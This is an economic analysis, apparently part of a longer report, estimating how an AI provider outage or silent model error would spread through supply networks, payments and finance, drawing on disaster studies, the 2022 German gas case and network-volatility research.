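IHS Markit's analysts did not rate inputs for shorter periods. Deadlines are a reasonable substitute, because an office service becomes critical when its buyer has to do something that can't be done without it. The table's entries are judgements based on that test, and its days are working days, so day 20 is four weeks after the failure.

| Service | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 20 |
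|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments and fraud checks | Critical for shops and restaurants | Critical, less so where customers carry cash | Important, as sellers find other ways to take payment |
| Ordering, stock and dispatch software | Critical for warehouses and online sellers | Critical for the same firms, important for many others | Important, with people doing part of the work by hand |
| Payroll | Non-critical, except on payday | Important for staff paid weekly | Critical |
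| Invoicing and credit checks | Non-critical for most | Important | Critical for firms short of cash |
| Bookkeeping and tax | Non-critical | Non-critical, unless a filing is due | Important |
| Legal work | Non-critical | Non-critical for most | Important for building, property and company sales |

Elliott and Jackson expect inputs to become easier to replace over time, which fits chips, where the first weeks are the worst. Several rows of this table show the opposite pattern, including payroll and invoicing, where the loss starts near zero, grows as deadlines arrive, and falls only after firms find a workaround. An analyst who assumed the same elasticity for every day would overstate the loss in the first week of a payroll failure and might understate it in the fourth.

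Firms also have crude ways to meet a deadline. An employer that loses its payroll service can pay everybody the same amount as last month. The staff get their money on time, but the employer later has to correct several thousand slightly wrong payments.

The table suggests that 13.1 per cent a day is too high for Scenario A's three days if the failed service mostly handles payroll, bookkeeping and legal work. The figure is more plausible if the service runs payments or warehouses.

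### What customers lost after earthquakes and hurricanes

Natural disasters let economists observe what happens to a healthy firm when its supplier suddenly can't deliver. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied major American disasters over 30 years. Listed companies in the United States must name any customer that accounts for more than 10 per cent of their sales, so the researchers could see who bought from whom. They compared the sales growth of firms whose supplier was headquartered in a disaster county with that of other firms in the same quarter.

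The customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, equal to between one and two working days of sales in a quarter. For every dollar of sales the suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. The customers' share prices fell by about 1 per cent. Firms that were not actively trading with the suppliers showed no such drop, so a general slump in demand after the disaster probably wasn't the cause.

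The losses appeared only when the supplier's product was "specific", or hard to buy elsewhere. Barrot and Sauvagnat judged this by whether the product trades on open markets, how much the supplier spends on research, and how many patents it holds. Software companies would probably count as specific because of their research spending. Payroll bureaus might not, since they offer much the same service, but a client cannot move its staff records to a new bureau in an afternoon. Nearly every supplier is hard to replace in the first days of an outage.

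The March 2011 earthquake in eastern Japan shows how far damage travels through supply chains. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 per cent of the country's output. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a credit agency's records of the suppliers and customers of about half of all Japanese firms. They compared firms at different distances from the disaster, counted in supply-chain links, with firms further away.

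| Link to firms in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Their customers | 3.8 |
| Their suppliers | 3.1 |
| Their customers' customers | 2.8 |
| Their suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 |

A fall of 3.8 points over a year is about nine and a half working days of sales, and most of these firms had no damage of their own. In Carvalho and colleagues' model, national GDP growth would have fallen by 0.21 points instead of 0.47 if firms inside the disaster area had not traded with firms outside it.

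They also report that Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019) found large drops in output at the American affiliates of Japanese multinationals in the months after the earthquake. This fits Barrot and Sauvagnat's remark in a VoxEU column that they expected similar results inside a single company when the division that makes a specific part stops work.

The studies disagree about how replaceable inputs are. Barrot and Sauvagnat's results imply that different suppliers' inputs are complements over a quarter, while Carvalho and colleagues estimate that they are weak substitutes over a year. Elliott and Jackson read this difference as evidence for their theory, since firms find new suppliers over the longer period. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two studies cover different countries and kinds of firm. Neither study examined a period as short as a week.

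### The German gas debate of 2022

Russian gas in Germany is the best-known case of an input that proved easier to replace than many people feared. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued over whether to stop buying Russian gas, which made up about half of their gas imports. Ministers and industry leaders warned of mass unemployment. In March, nine economists, including David Baqaee, whose work with Farhi supplied the formula for Scenario A, estimated that an immediate end to Russian energy imports would lower German GDP by between 0.5 and 3 per cent. They varied the elasticity of substitution to represent shorter and longer periods, as Elliott and Jackson describe.

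Russia then cut deliveries during the summer and stopped gas through the main pipeline at the end of August. The German economy still grew over 2022 as a whole and shrank by less than 1 per cent that winter. Germany bought more gas from other countries, and households and factories used less. Some chemical companies stopped making ammonia, which takes a lot of gas, and imported it instead. Their customers still got ammonia, even though the companies' own process for making it could not run without natural gas.

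A rough calculation shows that even a little substitution greatly reduces the damage from losing gas supplies. Suppose gas is worth 1 per cent of GDP and 30 per cent of it disappears, round numbers close to the German case. If nothing can replace gas, output falls by 30 per cent. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.1, which is very low, the formula used for Scenario A gives a loss of 2.3 per cent. Hulten's rule gives 0.4 per cent. The alarming forecasts in effect assumed almost no substitution.

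Germany's experience offers little reassurance about an AI outage. German buyers had six months between the invasion and the end of pipeline deliveries and used them to fill their storage tanks, while high prices gave everyone a reason to save gas. A firm whose AI provider fails suddenly has no such notice. The missing input in Scenario A is also five times as large a share of GDP, and half of it is lost at once. With the same elasticity of 0.1, daily output would fall by about 30 per cent.

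### Services cannot wait on a shelf, but much of the work can wait

A car plant with a week's stock of steering wheels can keep running for a week after a fire at its supplier. No firm keeps a stock of payroll runs or fraud checks, so an outage reaches clients immediately. In their pandemic model, Pichler and colleagues gave each industry one figure for how many days of inputs it keeps in stock and applied it to everything the industry buys, so a manufacturer with a month of steel also has a month of accounting. They noted that separate figures for each input would be hard to obtain. The shortcut does little harm for steel and cement, but it would make shortages of office services appear in the model too late.

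However, clients can often postpone the work. A firm that approves Monday's invoices on Thursday usually loses only time. Output is lost when the service is needed at a particular time. A restaurant that can't take cards at lunch loses those sales, because diners won't eat an extra lunch later in the week. A property sale that needs a lawyer's signature will probably still go through the next week.

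Barrot and Sauvagnat found no evidence that customer firms merely postponed sales after a disaster. If they had, their sales growth should have overshot later, and on average it did not. This is a serious reason to doubt that firms make up lost work. But the researchers measured sales by the quarter. If a customer firm lost three days of production in May and made up two of them in June, the quarterly figure would show only the one day still missing, with no overshoot later. Their result is therefore evidence against catch-up months later, but it can't settle how much a firm recovers within a few weeks of an outage.

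How fast firms catch up depends on their spare capacity. In Scenario A, the business-services sector loses half its work for three days, which leaves a backlog of one and a half days' normal work. If the firms can run 10 per cent above their usual rate, they need 15 working days to clear it. The model may be able to process its share overnight, in which case the speed of recovery depends on the people who review and approve the results.

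The order in which services return also matters. Pichler and colleagues (2020) found that reopening only a few industries could lower total output, because firms in the same supply chain restarted at different times. Similarly, if a provider restored service to its largest customers first, some of them might still have to wait for smaller firms that were offline.

### Scenario A over a quarter

The table halves the quarterly losses already estimated for Scenario A, on the assumption that firms catch up on half the lost work within the same quarter. The last two columns show how long the failure would have to last, at a constant daily loss, to reach the threshold of 0.5 per cent of quarterly GDP.

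| Elasticity | Daily loss | Three days, no catch-up | Three days, half caught up | Days to reach threshold, no catch-up | Days to reach threshold, half caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Hulten) | 3.4% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 9 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 0.23% | 0.12% | 6.5 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 13.1% | 0.63% | 0.31% | 2.4 | 5 |

Only the bottom row exceeds the threshold within three days, and it no longer does if firms recover about a fifth of the lost output. The assumption that they recover half is generous for the toy country, where households spend 80 of every 100 on restaurant meals. If the food makers recovered all their lost sales of packaged food and the restaurants recovered nothing, catch-up would be 20 per cent and the bottom row would be 0.50 per cent, almost exactly the threshold. A real country could recover more because it also makes cars, buildings and legal contracts, which customers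 will wait for.

Whether an outage counts as an economy-wide shock can depend on when it happens, even if the damage is the same. If it falls on the last three working days of March, the whole loss lands in first-quarter GDP and the catch-up in the second quarter's. With an elasticity of 0.2, the statistical agency would record a fall of 0.63 per cent and then a rebound, so the event would count as a shock. The same outage in mid-February might not.

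The length of the failure is at least as uncertain as the elasticity. A failure lasting six working days instead of three would double the quarterly losses in the table, though that is far longer than any outage AI providers' customers have experienced from technical faults. Daily losses might also rise in the second week as paydays and filing dates arrive, so the longer durations in the last two columns could be too long for office services.

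### Scenario B in one firm

With a silent error, most of the cost comes after the provider has fixed the fault. A hypothetical billing company sends 10,000 invoices a day for its clients. A quarter of them go through software that uses the faulty model, and one in five of those contains the error, so 500 invoices a day are wrong. After 15 working days, 7,500 of the 150,000 invoices sent are wrong.

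Finding the wrong invoices may be fairly easy. Once the provider has withdrawn the update, the company can run all the affected invoices through the repaired software overnight and compare the results. Correcting them is slower, because somebody has to cancel each wrong invoice, issue a new one, and settle the difference with a buyer who may already have paid. At 30 minutes each, the 7,500 corrections take 3,750 hours, nearly two years' work for one person. If the company has 20 clerks, they need 23 working days of doing nothing else.

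Each extra day before someone notices adds 250 hours of work, about a day and a half for the whole team. A company that sent all its invoices through the faulty software would have 30,000 to correct, which would take 15,000 hours.

One company could fix this problem by hiring about 94 temporary clerks for a week, and a few agencies in a large city could probably supply them. If 1,000 companies discovered the same error on the same Monday, they would need about 94,000 clerks that week. Their clients' accounts departments would need the same people, because each wrong invoice is also in a buyer's books. Higher pay would mostly move clerks from one company to another, adding few hours to the total beyond overtime and the work of people who come back from retirement.

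Pichler and colleagues offer a rough guide to how fast firms can recruit. They assume that an industry short of workers closes a thirtieth of the remaining gap each day, which they describe as rather rapid. At that speed, a company that needs 94 extra clerks would have about 15 after five days and 46 after 20. Few of the new hires would know its clients or its software. A company that had kept the staff who used to prepare invoices by hand would be in a much better position.

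Loss of trust would lengthen the shortage. Suppose the billing company decides to spend a minute checking each new invoice before sending it. That takes 167 hours a day, slightly more than its 20 clerks work in total, not counting the time to correct errors.

### Scenario B in the whole economy

For the illustrative country, the wrong invoices have a face value of 0.135, and the threshold for an economy-wide shock is 0.125 (half a per cent of a quarterly GDP of 25). Corrections alone would therefore have to cost nearly as much as the invoices were worth to reach that threshold. Suppose each correction takes an hour, split equally between the seller and the buyer, and an hour's work produces $80 of output. If the average invoice is for $2,000, each correction costs 4 per cent of the invoice's value, and the country loses about 0.02 per cent of a quarter's GDP. If the average is $200, the loss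 is about 0.2 per cent.

The larger danger is that the clean-up takes people away from their normal work, so that clients of the service firms get less of their usual service. The formula for Scenario A gives an estimate of the lost output. If corrections occupy a tenth of the business-services sector for 20 working days, the country loses about 0.2 per cent of a quarter's output, whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 0.2. If they occupy a fifth of the sector, the loss is 0.4 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5 and 0.55 per cent with 0.2.

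These estimates omit the decisions that firms made while the figures were wrong, such as ordering stock they could not afford. There is no good way to estimate the cost of those decisions in advance. In the first week, an outage does far more damage than the billing errors, so the decisions would have to be expensive to change the ranking of the two scenarios. By the fourth week the outage is over and firms have cleared most of its backlog, while the billing company's clerks are still correcting invoices.

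## Checking whether the supply network spreads or contains the shock

The estimates for Scenarios A and B assume a country with three sectors. A real country has hundreds of sectors and hundreds of thousands of firms, and the pattern of links between them can enlarge a loss or absorb it. For a long time most economists thought the pattern hardly mattered, because they expected losses in small sectors to average out across the economy.

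### Whether small shocks cancel out

Robert Lucas made this objection in 1977. In any year some sectors do unexpectedly well and others badly, so the surprises mostly offset one another. If n equal sectors have independent shocks with a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of total output is σ/√n. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) applies this formula to the United States. Productivity in a typical manufacturing industry strayed from its trend by about 5.8 per cent. At that level of detail the whole economy would have about 2,300 sectors, so GDP should vary by only about 0.1 per cent, but it actually varies by about 2 per cent.

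In 2011 Xavier Gabaix argued that firms are too unequal in size for their individual shocks to average out as Lucas's rule implies. If a retailer has sales equal to 2 per cent of GDP and its productivity has a standard deviation of 10 per cent, that firm alone gives GDP a standard deviation of 0.2 per cent. A million equal firms with the same volatility, and total sales of 1.5 times GDP, would produce only 0.015 per cent. When a few giants account for much of all sales, volatility still shrinks as the number of firms grows, but more slowly than under Lucas's rule.

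Acemoglu and colleagues gave a second reply, which depends on who supplies whom. In their model, wages are a share α of every sector's costs, purchased inputs are the rest, and households spend equally on n goods. A sector's shock starts with a weight of α/n in total output. The weight grows with the sector's customers, their customers and so on, and each step multiplies the effect by 1 − α. (These weights add up to 1, unlike Hulten's, because the paper measures shocks to the productivity of labour alone.)

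Suppose first that the sectors form a ring, in which each one buys all its inputs from its neighbour. A sector's weight is

α/n × [1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …] = 1/n

Every sector has the same weight, so the standard deviation of output is σ/√n, as Lucas expected. If each sector instead buys equally from all the others, a shock reaches every sector at once, but each receives only a tiny share of it, and each sector's weight is again 1/n.

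In a star, one sector supplies all the others and itself. Its weight is

α/n × [1 + n(1 − α) + n(1 − α)² + …] = α/n + (1 − α)

Only the first term vanishes as n grows, so volatility never falls below (1 − α)σ, however finely statisticians divide the economy.

The ring's volatility shrinks as fast as that of the evenly connected network, even though each sector has only one supplier. Acemoglu and colleagues prove the same for any network in which no sector's importance as a supplier grows without limit, provided that purchased inputs are not too large a part of costs. An analyst should therefore worry less about how few links a network has than about how much its suppliers differ in importance.

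### Hubs that share a supplier

In November 2008 the head of Ford asked the US Senate to rescue General Motors and Chrysler, Ford's main rivals. The three companies bought from many of the same parts makers, and Ford expected its own factories to stop within days if either rival's collapse shut down those suppliers. Acemoglu and colleagues call links of this kind second-order connections, and counting each sector's direct customers does not reveal them.

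Two hypothetical economies each have 10,000 sectors, including 100 hubs that supply 100 sectors each. In the first economy, the hubs are not connected to one another. In the second, one hub supplies the other 99, which supply the remaining sectors. The hubs have the same number of direct customers in both economies. The table uses the paper's formulas, with wages at half of costs and shocks with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. The 100-sector version has 10 hubs with 10 customers each.

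| Network | Standard deviation of output, 100 sectors | Standard deviation of output, 10,000 sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Evenly connected | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate hubs | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Hubs that share a supplier | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Star | 5.1% | 5.0% |

The American economy lies between the extremes. When Acemoglu and colleagues moved from 84 sectors to 483 in the 1972 tables, the effect of sector shocks fell by 29 per cent, where Lucas's rule implied 58 per cent. They estimate that volatility shrinks no faster than n^0.15 as the number of sectors, n, grows, compared with n^0.5 under Lucas's rule. With 2,300 sectors, this gives GDP a standard deviation of about 1.8 per cent, close to the real figure. They call the calculation suggestive because it assumes that the pattern in their tables holds at finer levels of detail. Separate sector shocks could therefore produce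 the observed volatility, but so could shocks common to all sectors.

Banks are among the top five American sectors by second-order connections, but not by direct ones. Payroll, accounting software and card processing are in the same position on a smaller scale, and an AI provider that serves all of them could be the shared supplier in the fourth row. But if the 99 hubs spent only 2 per cent of their input budgets on their common supplier, its weight in total output under the formula would drop from about 25 per cent to about half a per cent. That weight is suitable for a rise in the provider's price but, like the sales share, is far too low for an outage.

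An analyst can account for a shared AI provider by leaving it out of the network and treating its customers' failures as correlated. In the evenly connected economy, volatility then approaches σ√r as the number of sectors grows, where σ is the standard deviation of each sector's shocks and r is the correlation between any two sectors' shocks. With σ at 10 per cent and r at 0.25, volatility approaches 5 per cent, the same as for the star network. Lucas's argument that sector shocks average out requires them to be independent, and a shared model makes them correlated even when sectors buy evenly from one another.

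### Rare collapses and ordinary ups and downs

The standard deviation is a poor guide to the worst cases, both for GDP and for the number of firms failing on a given day. In *Microeconomic Origins of Macroeconomic Tail Risks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2017) define tail risk as how much more often very large downturns occur than they would under a normal distribution (a bell curve). US quarterly GDP growth from 1947 to 2015 had more large downturns than a normal distribution predicts. After they removed the quarters furthest from the average, the rest fitted the distribution well.

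In the model, tail risk arises when two conditions both hold. The first is that the sectors' own shocks are sometimes extreme. A fall of five standard deviations happens about once in 3.5 million draws under a normal distribution, but about once in 2,400 under a two-sided exponential distribution with the same standard deviation. The second is that the largest sectors are big enough, compared with the spread of all sectors' sizes, that their extreme shocks don't average out. If either condition fails, very large downturns are about as rare as a normal distribution implies.

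Volatility and tail risk can therefore move in opposite directions, and the paper suggests that this may have happened in the United States during the calm decades before 2008. AI could also lower volatility while raising tail risk. Suppose a model halves the small mistakes that payroll clerks make every week, but twice a decade fails at all payroll firms at the same time. After eight years without such a failure, an analyst who measured risk by the standard deviation would conclude that it had fallen.

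In this model, two economies with the same sales shares have the same tail risk, but their collapses look different. If a sector is large because households buy a lot from it, other sectors carry on more or less normally when it fails. If it is large because firms buy from it, many sectors shrink together. In 1973 and 2008, the only years between 1958 and 2009 with a two-standard-deviation fall in GDP, 10 and 14 per cent of 459 manufacturing industries also had two-standard-deviation falls by their own standards, compared with an average of under 3 per cent in other years. A failure in software or banking would probably make many sectors shrink together, so a central bank looking at the first data might mistake it for a general slump in demand.

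### Networks that break suddenly

In these models a slightly larger shock causes a slightly larger loss, but *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) studies networks that can collapse after a small change. Firms in its model make complicated products from customised inputs, such as an Airbus aircraft with an engine that Rolls-Royce designed for it. Each firm needs several such inputs and has more than one possible supplier for each. Each supply link works with probability x. A firm can produce only if, for every input, it has a working link to at least one supplier that can itself produce.

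Suppose each firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. If a share ρ of the firms at one stage can produce, a given supplier delivers with probability xρ, and both suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − xρ)². The share that can produce at the next stage is therefore

[1 − (1 − xρ)²]²

To find the share of firms at the end of the chain that can produce, we start with firms that need no customised inputs and repeat the calculation along the chain.

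| Chance that a link works | After 3 stages | After 10 stages | After very many stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 91% | 87% | 86% |
| 80% | 82% | 42% | 0% |

For very long chains, the break comes at about 84.4 per cent. Just above that point 79 per cent of firms can produce, and just below it none can. Elliott and colleagues call this a precipice. They find that firms' own decisions can leave a network at the precipice, partly because firms invest too little in their supply links, which is a problem for the choice of safeguards. When one product reaches the precipice, every product that depends on it, directly or indirectly, reaches it at the same time.

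A shared AI fault could push a network past such a threshold without directly stopping any sector. If suppliers everywhere used the same model to take orders and plan deliveries, a mild fault might lower each link's chance of working from 90 to 80 per cent. But firms can buy most office services off the shelf, and the threshold exists only where production needs several customised inputs at many stages. With three stages, the same fault would reduce the share of working firms from 97 to 82 per cent, a serious loss but not a collapse.

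Some supply relationships do not resume after the fault that broke them is fixed. *The Macroeconomics of Supply Chain Disruptions* (Acemoglu and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2024) models firms that gain from adapting to one another, bargain over the gains, and can end the relationship. Slides for an early version, *Firms, Failures, and Fluctuations* (Acemoglu and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2018), show the mechanism most clearly. In the slides, a specialised supplier pays a fixed cost to adapt its product to a single customer. If that customer fails, the supplier has nobody to sell to and almost certainly fails too, as do the firms that had adapted to it. The damage spreads from customers to suppliers, in the opposite direction to a shortage.

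A small company that has spent a year fitting an invoice checker to one bank's systems is in this position. If the model inside the checker makes silent errors and the bank cancels the contract, the company will not get the contract back when the model's provider fixes the problem a week later. Scenario B is more likely than Scenario A to end relationships this way, because customers usually forgive three days without service more easily than three weeks of wrong bills.

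### How much slack a network needs

Martin, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks*, simulated what happens as firms cut their inventories. Each simulated firm has a fixed number of randomly chosen suppliers, needs every input, and suffers its own independent productivity shocks. A supplier that runs short divides what it has among its customers in proportion to their orders. To justify leaving out prices, the paper cites François Geerolf's finding that an estimate of the 2022 gas crisis based on Baqaee and Farhi's approach needed a 35-fold price rise to balance supply and demand, whereas in reality much of the adjustment came from rationing and lost demand.

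With six suppliers per firm and a buffer of 2.6 periods' inputs, the simulated economy survived if the standard deviation of the shocks (in logarithms) was below about 0.78. Above that sharp threshold, large economies eventually crashed, with every firm's output falling almost to zero and never recovering. Output became much more volatile as the shocks approached the threshold. Shocks of this size are extremely large, since an ordinary bad draw would more than halve a firm's productivity, so 0.78 is not a forecast for any country.

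A fragile economy can look healthy for many periods before it crashes. In a simplified version of the model in which goods spoil almost at once, the number of periods before the crash is about σc/(σ − σc), where σ is the size of the shocks and σc is their size at the boundary. The crash comes after roughly 10 periods if the shocks are 10 per cent above the boundary, and after roughly 100 if they are 1 per cent above it. A few years without trouble are therefore weak evidence that firms hold enough slack.

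Firms can't stock payroll runs, but Martin and colleagues compare stocks to the spare minutes in a railway timetable, and office work has spare time too. A payroll firm whose clerks needed three days used to start three days before payday. If a model does the job in ten minutes, the firm may start on payday morning, and a two-hour outage that would not have delayed wages before would now make them late.

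### Pairs of firms that fail together

*Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* tests whether two failures together cause a greater loss than the sum of the losses each would cause alone. The researchers used Ecuador's 2015 tax records, which show the value of goods sold between individual firms, 86,385 in all. They simulated shutting down firms and traced the lost output through customers and suppliers until further changes were negligible. Expert ratings determined which inputs were essential.

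Customers in the simulation can replace a failed supplier if it had a small share of the industry output that was still available. A supplier with 5 per cent of the market is normally easy to replace. But if other failures have already removed 90 per cent of the industry's output, that supplier provides half of what is left, and its customers have few alternatives if it fails too.

Two firms failing together can cut output by far more than their separate failures would combined. In the shrimp and fish trade, the failure of one cargo-handling firm with a third of its market cut the trade network's output by 6.5 per cent. The failure of another, with 5 per cent of the market, cut it by 0.2 per cent. When both failed, output fell by 35 per cent. The joint failure of the largest and second-largest firms cut output by only 6.7 per cent, so ranking firms by size would not have identified the more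 damaging pair.

Few pairs of firms do much more damage by failing together than by failing separately. Among two million random pairs in the national network, 0.14 per cent caused a joint loss more than four times the sum of their separate losses, and most of these losses were tiny. The worst pair found would reduce output by a total of 0.36 per cent if the two firms failed separately and by 94 per cent if they failed together. On average, a random pair's joint loss was only 0.71 per cent larger than the sum of its separate losses.

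However, an AI failure hits the customers of one provider, who often do the same kind of work, rather than random firms. The mechanism that limits damage in the simulation fails when several suppliers of the same thing stop together. In 17 of the 32 worst pairs, the two firms were in different industries, and the damage combined in an industry that both disrupted. For example, a fault could hit some payroll firms and some payment processors that serve many of the same shops.

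The 94 per cent figure is an upper bound. The data do not cover imports, inventories or products, and the model does not include prices or timing. The researchers say such a cascade might take months to unfold, while Scenario A lasts three days.

### What sector tables miss

Most countries publish only sector tables, which treat all the firms in a sector as one firm. Diem, Borsos and colleagues measured the resulting error in *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks*, using records of 243,399 Hungarian firms and 1.1 million supply links from 2019. They took each firm's drop in employment between January and May 2020 as its pandemic shock and ran the same model on the firm network and on a table of 86 industries. Modelled output fell by 11.5 per cent with the firm network and 9.6 per cent with the industry table.

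They then drew 1,000 artificial shocks that hit different firms but had the same size in every industry. The industry table gave a loss of 9.6 per cent each time. The firm network gave losses of 10.5 to 15.3 per cent, so the table understated the loss by 19 per cent on average and by 37 per cent at worst. The gap remained when the researchers let firms replace any input with any other, so it did not come from assuming rigid inputs. In that case the firm network gave losses of 9.5 to 10.8 per cent and the table gave 5.5 per cent.

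The cause is that firms in the same industry buy from and sell to different industries. On average, two Hungarian firms in the same industry had only 23.5 per cent of their purchases and 19.3 per cent of their sales in common, measured by the industries they bought from and sold to. In the toy country, suppose the failed service firms make up 40 per cent of business services and nothing can replace them. If they serve restaurants and food makers in the usual proportions, output falls by 40 per cent. If they are the restaurants' only service suppliers, every restaurant closes and output falls by 80 per cent.

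The errors were largest in some of the sectors relevant to this report. The table understated the loss by 51 per cent in publishing, which includes software publishers, and overstated it by 150 per cent in the services that support finance and insurance. In insurance, the worst of the 1,000 shocks caused a loss 41 times as large as the mildest did.

In Scenario A, correcting for the largest Hungarian error would raise the quarterly loss from 0.23 to 0.37 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5, still below the 0.5 per cent threshold for an economy-wide shock. If the elasticity is 0.2 and half the work is caught up, the loss would rise from 0.31 per cent to about the threshold. This estimate is rough because a pandemic does not close the same firms as an AI outage, but it suggests that the network correction matters less than the elasticity.

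Where a tax authority has firm-level records, an analyst can look for the critical firms directly. In Ecuador's national network, the failure of any one of 64 firms would reduce output by more than 80 per cent. *ESRIcascade.jl* (2026) is a software package that runs this calculation quickly on large networks, where older programs need a lot of computation.

### A checklist by network feature

An analyst without such records can still ask about five features of the network. None of them always works in the same direction.

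| Feature | Usual effect | When the effect reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | Spread the shock | The hub is far steadier than its customers |
| Shared second-tier suppliers | Spread the shock | The same customers need all the services that share the supplier |
| Several suppliers per input | Contain the shock | Customers who switch overload the suppliers that still work |
| Spare capacity | Contain the shock | Buffers are so large that refilling them disrupts production |
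| Long chains | Spread the shock | Firms along the chain can partly do without the missing input |

By the rough measure in the table of networks, a star network of 100 sectors is less volatile than a ring network if the hub's shocks are less than about a sixth the size of the other sectors' shocks. A very reliable cloud company may meet that condition in ordinary years and still add to tail risk.

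Sharing a supplier can help when a business needs all the services involved to operate. Suppose a shop needs both payroll and card payments to stay open, and each relies on an AI provider that is down 1 per cent of the time. The shop closes about 2 per cent of the time if the two providers are independent, and 1 per cent if both services share one provider. Sharing a provider does harm if the second service is a backup for the first, because both fail together.

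Extra suppliers greatly reduce the risk of collapse when they fail independently. In the example based on Elliott and colleagues' model, production collapses if links work less than 84 per cent of the time, and a third supplier for each input lowers that threshold to 65 per cent. Martin and colleagues calculate that a firm with ten inputs needs about four possible suppliers for each to remove the danger of collapse, if it can switch between them immediately.

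Too much slack is unlikely to be a problem for payroll firms, but it can be for firms that stock goods. In Martin and colleagues' simulation, buffers of more than about five periods' inputs could make orders and output swing without any outside shock. For office services, it matters more whether the spare capacity depends on the provider that has failed.

Long chains give a fault more chances to do damage, as the figures for 3 and 10 stages show. But if workers can partly make up for a missing input, each step weakens the effect, which is why distance from final buyers lowers a sector's tail elasticity in Dew-Becker's model. The length of the outage also matters. If each firm in a chain can work for two days without a missing input, a three-day outage at the first supplier stops that supplier's direct customers for one day and does not stop their customers.

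## Adding the effects of finance and falling demand

If a bank stops working for three days, its clients go without a service, as a payroll firm's clients would, but they also go without money they had planned to pay others. Finance can therefore spread a failure in ways that an input-output table does not record, as claims go unpaid, the prices of widely held shares and loans fall, and people try to guess who will be in trouble next. The estimates for Scenario A, between 0.08 and 0.31 per cent of quarterly GDP once firms have caught up on half the lost work, leave out these effects. They also leave out any fall in spending by households whose pay is late or whose jobs seem insecure.

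### Payments that do not arrive

Before a bank releases a large payment, it checks for fraud and for names on sanctions lists. If a rented AI model does part of that check and stops responding, the bank can send payments unchecked, hold them, or go back to older software. A bank that holds its payments still receives payments from other banks. Money builds up in its account, the banks it owes run short of money, and some of them may hold back their own payments to be safe.

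In 2018 American banks sent one another about $2.8 trillion a day through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, and the five most active banks sent close to half of it. In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) used that year's records to simulate a cyberattack that stopped one of the five from sending payments for a day. For each of the five banks and each day of the year, they deleted the payments that bank had sent, left all other payments unchanged, and recalculated every other bank's end-of-day balance at the Fed. They called a bank impaired if its recalculated balance was more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days.

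On average, 6 per cent of the other banks were impaired, but they held 38 per cent of bank assets outside the bank that was hit, because the largest banks mostly pay one another. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), puts the share of assets at 31 per cent.

An impaired bank has an unusually low balance, which is far short of failure. The researchers also assume that the stricken bank can't send any payments. In an AI outage, its staff could probably release the largest ones by hand, which would considerably reduce the shortfall because a few payments make up much of the value. Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The 38 per cent covers a single day and omits about half of Fedwire's participants, who account for a quarter of payments. The estimate is also based on every other bank paying as normal. When the researchers let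 banks hoard cash, the number impaired hardly changed, but the payments that banks failed to make exceeded 2.5 times a day's GDP.

That last figure measures the value of payments, not lost output. American GDP in 2018 was roughly $80 billion per working day, so 2.5 times that is $200 billion, about 7 per cent of the value of Fedwire payments on an ordinary day. Daily payments are about 35 times daily GDP because most of them settle financial deals.

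The simulation doesn't depend on why the bank stopped sending payments, so its results also apply to an AI fault. In one respect they fit an AI fault better, because an attack would be timed for the worst day of the year and an accidental fault would not. But an AI fault could stop several banks at once. Eisenbach and colleagues simulated this using regulators' lists of the banks that each technology supplier serves. When a supplier with several large and medium-sized clients failed, an average of 60 per cent of banks by assets were impaired. That figure probably includes the clients themselves, so it isn't directly comparable with the 38 per cent.

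None of this gives an estimate of the loss in GDP, but the illustrative country shows how large the knock-on effect would have to be to reach the threshold of 0.5 per cent of quarterly GDP. Its firms and households pay 145 a year for goods and services, or 0.58 per working day. If Scenario A stops half of those payments for three days, 0.87 arrives late. With an elasticity of 0.2, Scenario A already reduces quarterly GDP by 0.31 per cent after catch-up. To reach the threshold, the late payments would have to cause a loss of output worth about 5 per cent of their value, or about 11 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5. Output could be lost, for example, because a food maker could not buy ingredients. The loss would depend on how much cash firms hold, since a food maker with a week's cash would lose nothing but one with no cash might stop production on the first day.

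### Trades that move together

Investors increasingly let AI models advise them or trade for them. If many of those models respond to the same news in the same way, they could all sell in the same minute and push share prices lower than the news justifies. Investors who had borrowed against their shares would then have to sell as well.

Economists at the Federal Reserve have found that AI models are less inclined than people to follow a crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used AI models to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. Traders are offered an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each sees past trades and a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, then buys, sells or does nothing. Traders herd when they ignore their signal and copy the trend.

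The professionals acted on their own signal in 46 to 51 per cent of decisions, depending on the version of the game. The AI models did so in 61 to 97 per cent. The professionals traded regardless of their signal about 20 per cent of the time. The models did this at most 9 per cent of the time, usually betting against the trend.

Those averages cover four models that behaved very differently. In the simplest version of the game, Llama 3 followed its signal 98 per cent of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so under 40 per cent of the time, less often than the professionals did. When the researchers made red the good signal and green the bad one, the models made very few rational decisions.

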